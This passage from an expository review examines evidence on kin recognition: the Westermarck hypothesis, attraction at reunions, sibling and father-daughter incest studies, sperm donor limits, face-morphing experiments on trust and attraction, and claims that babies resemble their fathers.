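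Greenberg and Littlewood concluded that these reports challenge both Westermarck and Freud. The challenge to Westermarck seems overstated, because he would have expected no aversion between people who had grown up apart. His hypothesis does not predict intense attraction, but it does not rule it out. The sense of recognising oneself is also hard to interpret. People who have just met a lost brother or sister have good reason to look for likenesses, and would probably find some in a stranger whom an agency had wrongly identified as their sibling.

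Popular accounts differ on the size of the study. BioEdge mentions interviews with several people, while Damn Interesting's *Too Close for Comfort* mentions more than 40 cases. Either number could be enough to describe an experience, but not to show how common it is.

### Why the percentages are not a rate

Damn Interesting also credits Greenberg and Littlewood with finding that attraction occurs in up to 50% of reunions, a figure many other popular accounts repeat. Kirsta, in *A Family Affair*, makes a looser claim, that adoption agencies increasingly regard the attraction as a common feature of reunions. But if Greenberg and Littlewood studied 40 cases of attraction, those cases cannot show what share of all reunions involve it.

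Even a count of everyone who came to a counselling service would not show how common attraction is among reunited relatives. Suppose that 10,000 people meet a lost relative and 1% of them, or 100 people, feel attracted. Half of these seek counselling because the feeling distresses them. Of the other 9,900, only one in 200 seeks counselling, for other reasons. The service then sees 50 people who felt attraction and about 50 who did not, so half its clients report the feeling although the true rate is 1%. Shame could also distort the figure in the opposite direction by keeping people who felt attracted away from the service. Nobody can tell which error is larger without knowing how many reunions took place and how many involved attraction.

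The percentages also lack a comparison group. A reunion brings together two adults who have often waited years to meet and who expect to matter to each other. Some would feel drawn to almost anyone they met in that way. Researchers would need to question people when they apply to trace a relative, and again after the meeting, to find out whether relatives are unusually attracted. They could then compare people who had never lived with the relative to people who had lived with them for a few years before the separation. If a shared childhood produces the aversion, attraction should be weaker the more years they spent together, much as aversion in Taiwan's minor marriages was weaker the older the girl was when she was adopted.

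### Brothers and sisters separated for part of childhood

Two surveys by Irene Bevc and Irwin Silverman tested the effect of shorter separations. *Early proximity and intimacy between siblings and incestuous behavior* (1993) compared university students who reported sexual contact with a sibling to a matched group who reported none. The two groups did not differ in sleeping arrangements or family attitudes to nudity. They did differ in separation for more than a year during the first six years of life, but the effect of separation depended on the kind of behaviour.

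A smaller proportion of separated siblings than of siblings who stayed together reported sexual behaviour short of intercourse. However, separated siblings were significantly more likely to report behaviour that the researchers called consummatory, which included attempted and completed intercourse but also acts that cannot cause pregnancy. Bevc and Silverman therefore suggested revising Westermarck's hypothesis to say that early association might not remove sexual interest between siblings, but might act as a barrier to the behaviour that could produce a child.

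In *Early separation and sibling incest*, Bevc and Silverman (2000) followed up the earlier evidence, which they acknowledged was equivocal. According to Pullman (2018), in *Examining the Roles of Early Proximity, Degree of Genetic Relatedness, and Disgust*, the two surveys found that siblings who had been apart in the first few years of life were more likely to have had intercourse, but no more likely to have had other sexual contact. This fits an evolutionary explanation, since only intercourse can lead to inbreeding.

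Opportunity might explain part of the same pattern. In the 2024 survey *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, participants gave curiosity and games as the main reasons for sexual contact with a sibling, and children who live apart have fewer chances to play together. The higher risk of intercourse might come from whatever caused the separation, because a young child who spends a year away from a sibling has often lived through a family breakdown, a serious illness or a period in care. In the same survey, people whose parent had sexually abused them had 3.7 times the odds of sexual contact with a sibling, after the researchers controlled for other factors.

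That survey also tested the kinship cues directly, among 1,863 adults, mostly from North America and Germany, who had at least one sibling of the opposite sex. About 13% reported some sexual contact with a sibling, and the rate was higher for half-siblings and step-siblings than for full siblings. Participants volunteered after seeing online notices, so the rate in the general population may be different. Each additional point on the scale of early closeness was associated with 17% lower odds of contact, but the association disappeared after the researchers controlled for everything else they measured (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no association).

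The second result is weaker evidence against Westermarck than it looks, because the analysis controlled for disgust at sibling incest and sexual interest in the sibling. If childhood closeness prevents incest by increasing disgust and reducing interest, holding both constant removes the effect the researchers wanted to measure. When they treated sexual interest as an intermediate step, they found a small indirect effect in the direction Westermarck predicted. MPA had no detectable effect, even among older siblings, which counts against the kinship-index model. People who resembled their sibling more had slightly lower odds of contact, which does not support the idea that resemblance attracts, though full siblings also tend to look more alike than step-siblings.

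Pullman also studied siblings, and her results were consistent with Westermarck's hypothesis, with disgust linking closeness to behaviour. Her study may share participants with the 2024 survey, since the same research group ran both with the same survey software.

### Fathers and daughters

If caring for a small child creates an aversion in the adult, men who were absent from their daughters' early lives should be more likely to abuse them. Hilda and Seymour Parker compared abusive fathers with fathers not known to have abused a child. They reported in their 1986 abstract, reproduced by PsychTable, that involvement in a daughter's early upbringing was a major difference between the groups. According to Pullman, 34% of the abusive fathers had been present in the home in those years, compared with 70% of the others. In 1995, Linda Williams and David Finkelhor did not find this difference in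 presence, but they found that abusive biological fathers had spent less time on caregiving.

These studies cannot show that caring for a child prevents abuse. A man with antisocial tendencies may be both less willing to look after a baby and more likely to abuse a child. Fathers whom the authorities have identified as abusers may also describe the past differently from fathers under no suspicion.

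*An Examination of the Westermarck Hypothesis and the Role of Disgust* (2019) reports a survey of 632 fathers in the United States and Canada, which Pullman carried out for her doctoral thesis. She recruited the men through a commercial panel, and 55% of the final sample were step-, adoptive or common-law fathers. Each man read four short stories about father-daughter incest, rated how disgusting and how wrong he found them, and answered questions that Pullman combined into a score for incest propensity. She measured closeness as the number of years he had lived with his own daughter.

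Years of living together predicted neither propensity nor disgust. Measured in standard deviations, the coefficients were −0.01 and −0.02, and the confidence intervals rule out anything larger than about 0.1 in either direction. Men who felt more disgust had lower propensity scores (−0.24). Biological fathers had lived with their daughters for an average of 9.1 years and the other fathers for 5.8, yet their propensity scores were nearly the same.

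Total years of living together are a poor measure of early closeness. A man who has lived with his three-year-old since her birth scores 3, while a stepfather who moved in when the girl was eight scores 8 by the time she is 16. Pullman also calculated a measure for the supposed critical period alone, and the published paper concluded that the results did not support Westermarck's hypothesis for fathers. But neither measure recorded how much a man had fed, comforted or played with his daughter. Wilson thinks this care is what matters, and it differed between the groups in Williams and Finkelhor's study.

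The propensity score has a more serious weakness, which is that it includes the men's judgements of a fictional offender. For each story, the men rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to continue in a similar situation, how arousing they found the story, and how likely the man in the story was to continue. A father who gave the lowest possible answer to every question about himself, and put the offender's likelihood of continuing at 6 out of 10, would score 32, and the sample's average was 31.7. Much of the variation may therefore reflect how the men judged the character, which would hide any real effect of closeness on the fathers' own inclinations. Seto (2024) used only the questions about the fathers themselves in a survey of 1,077 Brazilian fathers, and found at least some propensity in 11.4%.

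### Half-siblings conceived from the same donor

Children conceived with sperm from the same donor are half-siblings (r = 1/4) who usually grow up in different families. They may not know that they are related, or even that their parents used a donor. If two of them have a child together, the child's inbreeding coefficient, f, is 1/8, half that of a child of full siblings. For each harmful recessive gene that the donor carries, the child has a 1 in 16 chance of inheriting two copies. A child of full siblings has the same chance for each such gene carried by either of its two grandparents, so the average harm is greater.

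Many countries limit the number of children per sperm donor. In 1992, Dutch practitioners set the limit at 25, mainly because of the "very small" risk that half-siblings would unknowingly have children together, according to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *The maximum number of children per sperm donor* (2013). They wanted this risk to be no greater than the risk from unions between relatives in the general population. *Sperm donor limits that control for the 'relative' risk* argues that such limits have no evidence base.

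By a rough calculation, the risk that children of the same sperm donor will become couples by chance depends on the number of children per donor, even when the total number of donor-conceived people stays the same. A donor with 25 children, 12 boys and 13 girls, has 156 possible couples among them, so 1,000 such donors would have 156,000. If everyone chose one partner at random from 500,000 people of a suitable age, the expected number of these couples in the whole generation would be about 0.3. If 250 donors had 100 children each, the total number of children would be the same, but there would be 625,000 possible couples and the expected number would be about 1.3. Gènéthique's *Seventeen British sperm donors have fathered more than five hundred children* (2018) reports figures from the British fertility regulator that work out at about 30 children for each of the seventeen donors.

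Geography matters more, because if all the half-siblings lived in one area and chose from 10,000 possible partners, the expected number of couples would rise from 0.3 to about 16. Yee reports on a survey of members of the Donor Sibling Registry, a website that connects people with the same donor, and notes that some sibling groups are concentrated in particular places. Many participants worried about starting a relationship with a half-sibling. The Washington Times (2010) describes the same worry among donor-conceived adults in a survey from the Institute for American Values, which campaigns on family issues. These surveys cannot show how many such couples exist.

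The calculation assumes that half-siblings are no more attracted to each other than to other people. If people prefer partners who resemble them, it underestimates the number of couples. Half-siblings who meet by chance would be a better test of this preference than adoption reunions, because they don't know they are related, so neither the taboo nor the emotion of finding a lost relative can affect their feelings. Researchers could use DNA tests to count the couples in which both partners have the same donor and compare the number with what chance would produce. The test will become harder as more countries end donor anonymity, because people who know their donor's identity can check before they start a relationship.

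## Do people treat faces that resemble their own as kin?

Half-siblings who meet as strangers have no shared childhood, so they could recognise each other only by physical cues such as face or smell. A face can work as a kinship cue only if relatives look alike enough for people to notice and the likeness changes how people treat each other. There is good evidence that people notice family likeness, but researchers disagree about whether it makes people trust each other more or feel less attracted to each other.

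### How well do strangers spot relatives?

For *Human ability to detect kinship in strangers' faces* (2009), Kaminski, Dridi and colleagues collected photographs of 219 people from 32 families. They cut out the faces, evened out the brightness and placed them in pairs on a grey background. Fifty-nine students, 54 of them women, had up to 20 seconds to judge whether the two people in each pair belonged to the same biological family. Half of the 118 pairs were related, and each type of relative had a comparison set of unrelated pairs of the same ages and sexes.

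The students called siblings related more often than not, and grandparents and grandchildren too. They split about evenly on cousins, and on aunts or uncles with their nieces or nephews. They must still have seen some likeness between cousins, because they usually called unrelated pairs unrelated. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored at least 0.65 for every type of relative. A score of 0.65 means roughly that someone shown one related and one unrelated pair would pick the related pair 65% of the time. The photographs limited what anyone could see, since even when a pair showed the same person at two different ages, the students called it related only 77% of the time for men and 68% for women.

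Grandparents and aunts are equally related to a child (r = 1/4), yet the students recognised grandparents more easily. Kaminski and colleagues suggest that grandparents spend more time with the child, so a shared diet and surroundings may make them look more alike. They also suggest that uncertain paternity reduces relatedness to an uncle more than to a grandparent. This second effect must be small, because even if one child in 20 had a father other than the assumed one, the average r would be about 0.24 for a father's mother and 0.23 for a father's brother. Photographs from one family's album may also look alike because they were taken with the same camera.

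Kaminski and colleagues note that earlier studies of siblings, by Laurence Maloney and Maria Dal Martello in 2006 and by Lisa DeBruine's group in 2009, had higher success rates, possibly because their photographs were more uniform. Robinson, Shao and Fu (2020), in *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship*, describe a test in which people judged whether pairs of photographs showed a parent and child. They were right 67% of the time on average, with individual scores ranging from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 90%. A computer program did about 4 percentage points better. The photographs showed public figures, so some judges may have recognised the families.

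Dal Martello and Maloney also covered parts of the face and found more information about kinship in the upper half than in the lower. They concluded that judges did not use the spatial relationship between the two halves, because seeing the whole face helped no more than two independent clues would. DeBruine's group later found that the halves carry some of the same information. If so, seeing both should help less than two independent clues would, and judges who did better than this overlap would allow may have been using the arrangement after all. However, *Facial Kinship Verification*, a review of the field, reports that turning faces upside down made little difference to kinship judgements. Inversion mainly disrupts the perception of how features are arranged, so this result favours the original conclusion.

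In these tests, people seem to judge kinship mostly by how similar two faces look. Brodo and Grosso (2019), in *On the Complexity of Visual Judgement of Kinship*, found that judgements of kinship and of similarity were closely related. According to Bressan and Kramer (2015), in *Human Kin Detection*, observers' judgements of how much two strangers resemble each other also depend heavily on whether they believe the two are related. Experimenters studying resemblance therefore have to change the face without telling participants.

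### How researchers make a lookalike

Researchers use morphing software to blend a photograph of the participant with one of a stranger. The software matches points on the two faces, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, and moves each point part of the way from one face to the other. If the participant's eyes were 66 mm apart and the stranger's were 61 mm apart, a blend with 40% of the participant's face would have eyes 63 mm apart. The software blends skin tone and texture in the same way.

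To make a male face that resembles a woman's, researchers can add part of the difference between her face and the average woman's to an average man's face. Mixing her face directly with a man's would make the result look less masculine. If her nose is 4 mm longer than the average woman's, adding half the difference gives the male face a nose 2 mm longer than the average man's. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Sense of Family*, DeBruine calls faces made this way "virtual siblings".

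Participants rarely notice their own features because most of the face comes from someone else, and researchers usually leave out the hair and clothes that help people recognise themselves. They also photograph participants in advance and give another reason for doing so. In one experiment, two of 66 students recognised their own face. The University of Aberdeen's *Trustworthy not lustworthy* reports that none did in DeBruine's study of attraction.

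### Do people trust lookalikes?

In DeBruine (2002), *Facial resemblance enhances trust*, participants played a game with partners whose photographs they saw on a screen. The first player could take a modest, equal payment for both players, or trust the second player with a larger sum, which the second player could share fairly or mostly keep. McMaster University's *Facing the truth* reports that participants trusted lookalike partners more than two-thirds of the time and other partners half the time. Other people who played with the same pictures trusted both sets equally, so the lookalikes did not simply have more trustworthy faces. Partners who resembled film stars gained no extra trust, so recognising a face did not by itself increase trust.

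However, resemblance did not make participants more generous. When they played second, they betrayed lookalikes as often as other partners. This fits poorly with an explanation based on kinship, because Hamilton's rule concerns what a person gives up for a relative. Someone who unconsciously took a partner for a brother should have been less willing to cheat him.

Giang, Bell and Buchner (2012), in *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?*, point out that this experiment had only 24 participants. They also object to the method behind DeBruine's most reliable results, in which participants choose between versions of one composite face that differ only in whose features they contain. Because the faces are otherwise identical, even a very weak preference can decide the choice. Outside the laboratory, people can also judge someone by how they behave, speak and smile.

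Giang and colleagues therefore blended each participant's face with many different real faces and showed the results one at a time. Their 58 students played with 40 partners of their own sex. Half the partners had 40% of the student's own features, and the other half had 40% of another student's. In each round, the student put 15 or 30 cents into a joint venture. If the student put in 30 cents and the partner matched it, the computer added a third to the 60 cents and each player received 40. If the partner put in nothing, the 30 cents grew to 40, each player received 20, and the student lost 10 cents. Half the partners of each kind cheated.

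Students trusted lookalikes no more than others, investing as much with them (P = .87), even in the first rounds. They did not rate lookalikes as more likeable. When they could not remember how a partner had behaved, they were no more likely to guess that a lookalike had cooperated. Resemblance did affect how they processed the faces, because they remembered lookalikes better, scoring 0.44 against 0.37 on a recognition scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

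The null result is informative because the same game had previously detected effects of smiling and likeable faces. The sample gave a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of resemblance, although it could easily have missed a small one. To check the strength of the morphs, Giang and colleagues had 16 other people rate them, and these raters judged the students and their morphs to be more closely related than real parents and children. But the raters saw the two faces side by side, while the players had to compare each partner with a mental image of themselves.

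Giang and colleagues think that people may transfer some of their feelings about relatives to anyone who resembles them, as they do with friends, and that this tendency is too weak to be an evolved adaptation for recognising kin. They also point out that their game rewarded trust only when the partner returned it, whereas kin selection can favour giving without return. A better test would be a game in which one player decides how much money to give away. Studies of voters have been no more consistent. Researchers blended voters' faces into photographs of politicians in several experiments, but only one found that resemblance affected political preference regardless of other factors.

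### Are people less attracted to lookalikes?

DeBruine's 2005 study, *Trustworthy but not lust-worthy*, tested whether the same resemblance that increases trust reduces sexual interest. Students chose which opposite-sex faces seemed more trustworthy, and which they would prefer for a short-term relationship, such as a one-night stand, and for a long-term one. They found their own virtual siblings more trustworthy than other students did, but less attractive for a short-term relationship, where the response against lookalikes was strongest.

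This is what we would expect from a kinship cue. The difference between short-term and long-term relationships is harder to explain, because inbreeding is equally harmful to children of both. DeBruine argues that sexual appeal matters most for short-term relationships. People choosing a long-term partner also want someone they can trust, so the effects of resemblance on trust and sexual appeal could cancel each other out. This is reasonable, but the theory is hard to test with long-term relationships because almost any result would fit it.

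DeBruine and colleagues followed this up in *Opposite-sex siblings decrease attraction, but not prosocial attributions, to self-resembling opposite-sex faces* (2011). People with a sibling of the opposite sex were less attracted than other people to opposite-sex faces that resembled their own, but trusted those faces just as much. Growing up with a sibling may therefore teach people which faces to avoid as partners. This result is a problem for the theory that a single kinship index controls both altruism and sexual aversion. If having a brother made a woman's mind treat men who resemble her as closer kin, she should trust them more as well as desire them less. A single index could explain the result only if having a brother made her sexual aversion more sensitive to that index.

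*Westermarck, Freud, and the Incest Taboo* (Fraley and Marks, 2010) reported the opposite effect on attraction in three experiments with students. In the first, a photograph of the participant's opposite-sex parent, or of somebody else's parent, appeared before each stranger's face, too briefly to notice. Participants found the strangers more sexually attractive after seeing their own parent. Mind Hacks' *Attraction runs in the family* (2010) also describes this subliminal exposure to images of close relatives. In the second experiment, participants preferred blended faces that contained more of their own features. In the third, participants who believed that the blends contained their own image found them less attractive than those who did not.

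Fraley and Marks concluded that Freud was right that people are drawn to features like their own, and that the incest taboo suppresses the attraction once they know they are related. But participants in the third experiment may have been reluctant to admit being attracted to a face made from their own. Fraley acknowledged that people may prefer familiar images because they are easier to process, which could explain the first two experiments without any desire for relatives. According to the British Psychological Society, Fraley and Marks attribute the lack of attraction between people raised together to taboo and habituation. Taboo is a poor explanation for the evidence from Taiwan, where families raised couples together and then demanded that they marry. Habituation, a loss of interest through constant contact, is much closer to what Westermarck proposed.

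Lieberman and colleagues replied in *The Relationship Between Familial Resemblance and Sexual Attraction* (2011) that any species whose close relatives interact when sexually mature should have mechanisms for avoiding inbreeding, and that evidence from many species supports this. Even if they are right, the mechanism need not respond to faces. Their own model relies mainly on coresidence, and the participants had never lived with the strangers in the photographs. The results of Fraley and Marks therefore conflict with the idea that facial resemblance reduces attraction, but not with Westermarck's hypothesis.

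A sibling's face may be a better test than the participant's own, because before there were good mirrors, people would have known their siblings' faces far better than their own. Marcinkowska, Moore and Rantala (2013), in *An experimental test of the Westermarck effect*, made opposite-sex faces that resembled participants' siblings. Women rated these faces as less sexually attractive than the average morph, while men rated them as more attractive. Resemblance to the participant's own face made no difference to either sex's ratings, which conflicts with the findings of DeBruine and those of Fraley and Marks.

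Marcinkowska and colleagues explain the sex difference by the greater harm inbreeding does to women's reproductive success. This could explain why men's aversion is weaker, but not why they preferred faces like their sisters'. Men in the 2007 study of siblings found incest with their sisters disgusting. If men are averse to sex with their sisters but like women who resemble those sisters, their aversion must be to the sister herself rather than to her features.

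*Discriminating Males and Unpredictable Females*, a 2014 study, compared faces containing varying amounts of the participant's features with faces containing the same amounts of somebody else's. Men again preferred the faces that resembled their own, while women had no clear preference. These conflicting results fit the 2021 meta-analysis of mate choice, which found no general avoidance of kin in humans.

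### Familiarity, average faces and liking oneself

People may prefer lookalikes for reasons unrelated to kinship. According to *Startling similarity*, the preference would also fit two well-documented biases: people tend to think well of anything connected with themselves and to like whatever they have often seen. DeBruine's film-star test counts against a simple familiarity effect, but most people have seen their own face far more often than any film star's.

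Both biases should make a face seem more trustworthy and more attractive, so neither can easily explain why resemblance increased trust but reduced short-term attraction. In *Visual adaptation to masculine and feminine faces influences generalized preferences*, researchers showed people masculine or feminine faces. People then preferred new faces like those they had just seen, and the exposure also affected how trustworthy they found masculine faces. The researchers concluded that visual exposure alone cannot explain why responses to self-resemblance depend on the context. This argument depends on the evidence that resemblance reduces attraction, and Fraley and Marks did not find that reduction.

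Blending can also bias the results, because it makes a face more average and people tend to find average faces attractive. An experiment that compared blended lookalikes with untouched photographs would therefore exaggerate the appeal of resemblance. Comparing blends only with other blends solves much of this problem. Men in the 2014 study found the fully average woman most attractive, but at each strength of blending they preferred faces with their own features to faces with someone else's.

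Krupp, DeBruine and colleagues dealt with averageness more directly in their 2012 study, *Kin recognition*. They made pairs of opposite-sex faces that differed from the average by the same amount in opposite directions. If a participant's nose was longer than average, one face had a longer nose and the other a shorter one. As in DeBruine's 2005 study, a face's resemblance to the participant had opposite effects on judgements of its trustworthiness and attractiveness. With this design, averageness could not explain the result. Participants still had to choose between two artificial faces, the kind of task that Giang and colleagues criticised.

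Trust can also affect how similar a face seems to one's own. Farmer, McKay and Tsakiris (2013) had participants play a game with a trustworthy and an untrustworthy partner. Participants saw the trustworthy partner's face as more like their own and felt closer to that partner, rating the relationship 3.34 compared with 2.07 for the other. A partner's behaviour in a game cannot change how closely related they are to the participant, so perceived resemblance must partly reflect how people feel about each other. People's own reports of who looks like them are therefore a poor measure of genetic likeness. The morphing experiments avoid this problem because the researchers controlled the resemblance.

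### Why, then, do couples look alike?

Couples tend to look somewhat alike, which is surprising if resemblance reduces sexual attraction. This may be partly because people choose partners from those they meet, who often share their ancestry, age and way of life. A couple from one valley would probably look more alike than two people picked at random from the whole country, even if neither partner cared about resemblance. To show a preference for resemblance, researchers would have to compare each person's partner with the others they could have chosen.

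Sexual imprinting on a parent is another possibility. Live Science reports a study in which women's husbands resembled the women's adoptive fathers, whose features the women could not have inherited. *Like father, like self* (Watkins, DeBruine and colleagues, 2011) reports that women who felt emotionally closer to their fathers had stronger preferences for male faces that resembled their own. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that having a brother reduces attraction to such faces. A woman's father and brother both share her features and her home, so by Westermarck's account she should be averse to both. Perhaps a girl learns what a good partner looks like from her father and whom to avoid from her brother, but this explanation was proposed after the results were known.

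Evolutionary researchers have also suggested that the best partner is neither a close relative nor someone very distantly related. A study of Icelandic couples born over 165 years found that those who were third or fourth cousins had the most grandchildren. If people use faces to find such partners, mild resemblance should attract them and strong resemblance should put them off. But faces are unlikely to guide anyone towards a third cousin in particular, because the students in Grenoble found it hard to recognise even first cousins, whose r is 1/8, and r is only 1/128 between third cousins and 1/512 between fourth cousins. People could still prefer mild resemblance, but most morphing experiments have not tested for this, because the faces they use look about as closely related to the participant as a parent or sibling.

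## Do babies look like their fathers, and do fathers act on it?

A woman knows that the baby she gives birth to is hers, but a man can only infer that it is his. Sometimes the biological father is not the mother's recognised partner, which biologists call extra-pair paternity. Seeing the mother nurse the baby doesn't tell a man whether he is the father, and years of living with a child show only that it belongs to his household. Facial resemblance might help him tell, because two children of the same woman can differ in how much they look like him. For this cue to work, children must look enough like their fathers for men to notice, and men must give more to the children who resemble them.

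### Can strangers match babies to their fathers?

In 1995, the psychologists Nicholas Christenfeld and Emily Hill reported in *Nature* that one-year-olds look like their fathers but not like their mothers. They used photographs of children from 24 families at the ages of 1, 10 and 20. Their judges were 122 volunteers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1-Year-Olds Found to Look Like Their Fathers, Not Mothers*. For each child, a judge saw three men or three women, one of whom was the parent, and rated how much each adult resembled the child. A judgement counted as correct if the parent got the highest rating, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one-year-olds, the judges picked out 49.2% of fathers but did no better than chance with mothers. At 10 and 20, the children did not reliably resemble either parent. Christenfeld and Hill suggested that natural selection had favoured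 babies who looked like their fathers, because men would then invest more in them.

They compared each score with chance but never compared fathers directly with mothers. A direct comparison is needed because one score can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two hardly differ. The omission probably made no difference here. If their families varied as much as those in a later Belgian study, chance alone would produce a 16-point gap only about once in 100 times. Other researchers had trouble repeating the result.

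Brédart and French (1999), in *Do Babies Resemble Their Fathers More Than Their Mothers?*, showed 180 students photographs of children from 28 families at the ages of one, three and five. Each student saw children of one age and tried to pick out either their mothers or their fathers, choosing from three adults each time. The same group had already failed to reproduce the 1995 result with 200 other people. Christenfeld and Hill declined to share their photographs, so the group could not check whether the original faces were unusual. French, Brédart and colleagues (2000), in *The Resemblance of One-year-old Infants to Their Fathers*, tried again with 32 new families and 44 new judges, and also timed the answers. Judges were no faster with fathers than with mothers.

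Bressan and Grassi ran a more independent test in Italy, reported in *Parental resemblance in 1-year-olds and the Gaussian curve*. They asked 80 people to match 40 infants to a parent, choosing from three adults each time, and varied the two unrelated adults from judge to judge so that no baby's score depended on one pair of strangers. The table shows how often judges chose correctly.

| Study | Child's age | Fathers | Mothers |
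|---|---|---|---|
| Christenfeld and Hill | 1 | 49% | about 33% |
| Brédart and French | 1 | 43% | 40% |
| Brédart and French | 3 | 44% | 44% |
| Brédart and French | 5 | 47% | 47% |
| French and colleagues | 1 | 38% | 40% |
| Bressan and Grassi | about 1 | 48% | 50% |

On its own, the 1999 study could not rule out an advantage for fathers of up to about 13 points at age one. The other two studies make an advantage of that size unlikely, since both found a slight advantage for mothers. All three found that babies resemble their parents, but only weakly, with judges picking the wrong adult at least half the time.

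Bressan and Grassi have a plausible explanation for the 1995 result. In their data, babies looked more like women than like men, whether or not the adults were their parents, probably because women's faces are more childlike. This can make a father easier to pick out even when the baby looks more like its mother. For example, judges might rate a baby's likeness to its mother at 5 and to two unrelated women at 4, but its likeness to its father at 4.5 and to two unrelated men at 3. The father then stands out from the other men by 1.5 points, while the mother stands out from the other women by only 1. The result would therefore depend on which strangers the researchers chose. In earlier experiments with eight-year-olds, judges were better at picking out fathers in two tests that used one set of strangers, and better at picking out mothers in a third that used the same parents but different strangers.

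Some babies might also look like their mothers and others like their fathers, which would cancel out in the averages. Bressan and Grassi tested this by subtracting each baby's likeness to its mother from its likeness to its father. The differences formed a single bell curve centred close to zero, not two groups. They conclude that most babies resemble both parents about equally, but that is too strong, because only 40% of babies were within two points of zero on a scale from −10 to 10.

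Resemblance seems to grow with age. Judges gave the lowest possible rating to nearly 20% of pairings of one-year-olds with their own parents, compared with under 5% for eight-year-olds and adult children. Brédart and French found that students recognised boys' parents more often when the boys were five than when they were one or three, while girls' age made no difference. But when they analysed the results by family instead of by judge, neither age nor its interaction with sex had a significant effect, so a few of the 14 boys may account for the result. In 2000, the biologist Denson McLain and colleagues found that judges identified newborns' mothers more easily than their fathers, the reverse of what Christenfeld and Hill had reported for one-year-olds.

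### What do mothers and relatives say?

People comment on a baby's likeness to its father far more often than these results justify. Daly and Wilson (1982), in *Whom are newborn babies said to resemble?*, used videotapes of mothers just after birth and questionnaires from parents and relatives on both sides. All these groups mentioned the father's likeness more often than the mother's, especially for sons. Twenty-five parents reported that "everyone" or "many people" had said the baby looked like its father, and none reported this about the mother. Many fathers were sceptical or reserved about the comments.

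J. M. Regalski and Steven Gaulin later found the same bias among mothers in Mexico. In McLain's study, mothers were more likely to say that the newborn looked like its father, although strangers found it easier to match the baby with its mother. Whitfield's *Deception fuels domestic bliss* reports that McLain also found that mothers remarked on the likeness more when their partner or his relatives were present. This would be expected if the comments serve to reassure the man, but also if mothers are simply being tactful, since people tend to compliment those who are present.

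Parents can be more accurate about whom their child resembles when asked in private. Alexandra Alvergne, Charlotte Faurie and Michel Raymond questioned each parent this way for a 2010 paper, whose abstract TIME quotes. The two parents generally agreed about whom the child resembled, and their answers matched its actual resemblance to the father.

The bias appears even before anyone can see the child's face clearly. *Almost all unmarried pregnant women say that the fetus resembles the father* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study in which Carlota Batres and colleagues asked 190 expectant parents at one clinic, most of them there for the 20-week scan, whom the fetus looked like. Seventy-four per cent of the mothers named the father, while the fathers were almost evenly split between naming themselves and naming the mother. Among women who were living with or dating the father but not married to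 him, 93% named him, compared with 69% of wives.

The difference between married and unmarried women fits the idea that mothers reassure men whose commitment is less secure. But if half the parents were women and a fifth of those were unmarried, the 93% comes from at most about 19 people. The number may be smaller, because parents could also answer that the fetus looked like nobody, and the published percentages for mother and father add up to 100 without those answers. The result does show that people can claim a likeness to the father without looking, but not why they do so.

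### When would a baby gain by looking like its father?

Christenfeld and Hill considered only half of the problem, because a face that reveals the biological father helps a baby if he is the man raising it but harms it if he isn't. The harm could be severe. Brédart and French cite Daly and Wilson's finding that, in the United States in 1976, children living with a substitute parent were 65 times as likely to die from abuse as those living with their biological parents. That figure concerns adults who knew the child was not theirs, so it cannot show how a man treats a child he only suspects is not his.

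A simple calculation shows how the two effects balance. Let a child have an 80% chance of reaching adulthood if its mother's partner is certain that he is the father, and a 40% chance if he is certain that he is not. A baby whose face gives no clue leaves him slightly unsure, so its chance is 76%. If p is the proportion of babies with another father, the average survival of babies who clearly resemble their biological fathers is:

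80% × (1 − p) + 40% × p = 80% − 40% × p

With p at 2%, this gives 79.2%, so resemblance is better than anonymity. With p at 20%, it gives 72%, so anonymity is better. The two are equal when p is 10%, because the occasional severe harm of looking like the wrong man then equals, on average, the small constant harm of doubt.

These numbers assume that men are equally unsure of paternity whether infidelity is common or rare. If a man's doubts increase with p, resemblance helps babies less. If he withholds care from an anonymous baby in exact proportion to the chance that it isn't his, its survival is 80% − 40% × p, the same as with resemblance. But a cautious man would withhold less, since the baby is probably his own. If he withholds half as much, anonymous babies survive at 80% − 20% × p, and anonymity is better whenever there is any extra-pair paternity. Mark Pagel similarly found with a mathematical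 model in 1997 that even a little uncertainty about paternity selects against resemblance.

Bressan and Grassi argue that fathers would not want their children to look like them if the children would do better without the likeness. A man gains if he can identify and neglect another man's child, but loses if other men can identify and neglect the children he has fathered with their partners. Every child raised by a man who wrongly believes he is the father involves one man who would gain from being able to tell and one who would lose, and the same man may be in both positions with different children. The advantage and disadvantage therefore cancel out across the population. They suggest that a man would benefit most if his children looked slightly like him and people generally tended to see a likeness wherever they believed there was one.

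Brédart and French use the theory to explain their null result, but they go further than the evidence allows. They argue that few women would have risked an affair if babies had clearly resembled their fathers, so the existence of affairs shows that resemblance is weak. But women might have had affairs anyway, perhaps with men who looked like their partners or at times when conception was unlikely. The balance between resemblance and anonymity also depends heavily on how often men unknowingly raise other men's children, and their estimates of that rate came from old blood-group studies and ranged up to 30%.

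### Do unfaithful men have sons who look less like them?

Stone (2021), in *Who's the Daddy?*, applies the same reasoning to differences between men. A faithful man's children nearly all live in his own household, where looking like him protects them. A promiscuous man is more likely to have children whom other men are raising, and those children are safer if they look like their mothers. Stone therefore predicts that the more promiscuous a man is, the less his children will resemble him. A woman whose children have different fathers also gains if they all look like her, so Stone expects children to clearly take after their father only when both parents are faithful.

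He tested this by asking 83 students to rate, from 1 to 9, how much 37 male celebrities looked like their sons. He scored each father's promiscuity by the number of relationships that newspapers and other sources attributed to him. Average likeness fell from 5.57 for the 15 men with one relationship to 4.47 for the two men with six. Stone reports that promiscuity explains 75% of the variation in likeness.

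That figure describes six group averages, not the 37 individual father-son pairs. Grouping the pairs removes most of the differences between them, since the averages for individual pairs ranged from 4.0 to 7.5. By a rough estimate from the published slope, the number of relationships explains about a tenth of the variation between pairs. Stone's resampling test also exaggerates the certainty of the result, because it shuffled each student's ratings separately even though all the students rated the same faces. A second measure of promiscuity, the number of women with whom a man had children, is closer to what the theory is about but produced no significant result.

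Another problem is that some students may have recognised the fathers, who included Frank Sinatra. Famous men may also have more relationships on record simply because reporters follow them more closely. Stone acknowledges the recognition problem and recommends repeating the experiment with better controls. He offers only a speculative mechanism, in which genes for promiscuity become linked to genes that make a man's features less likely to show in his children.

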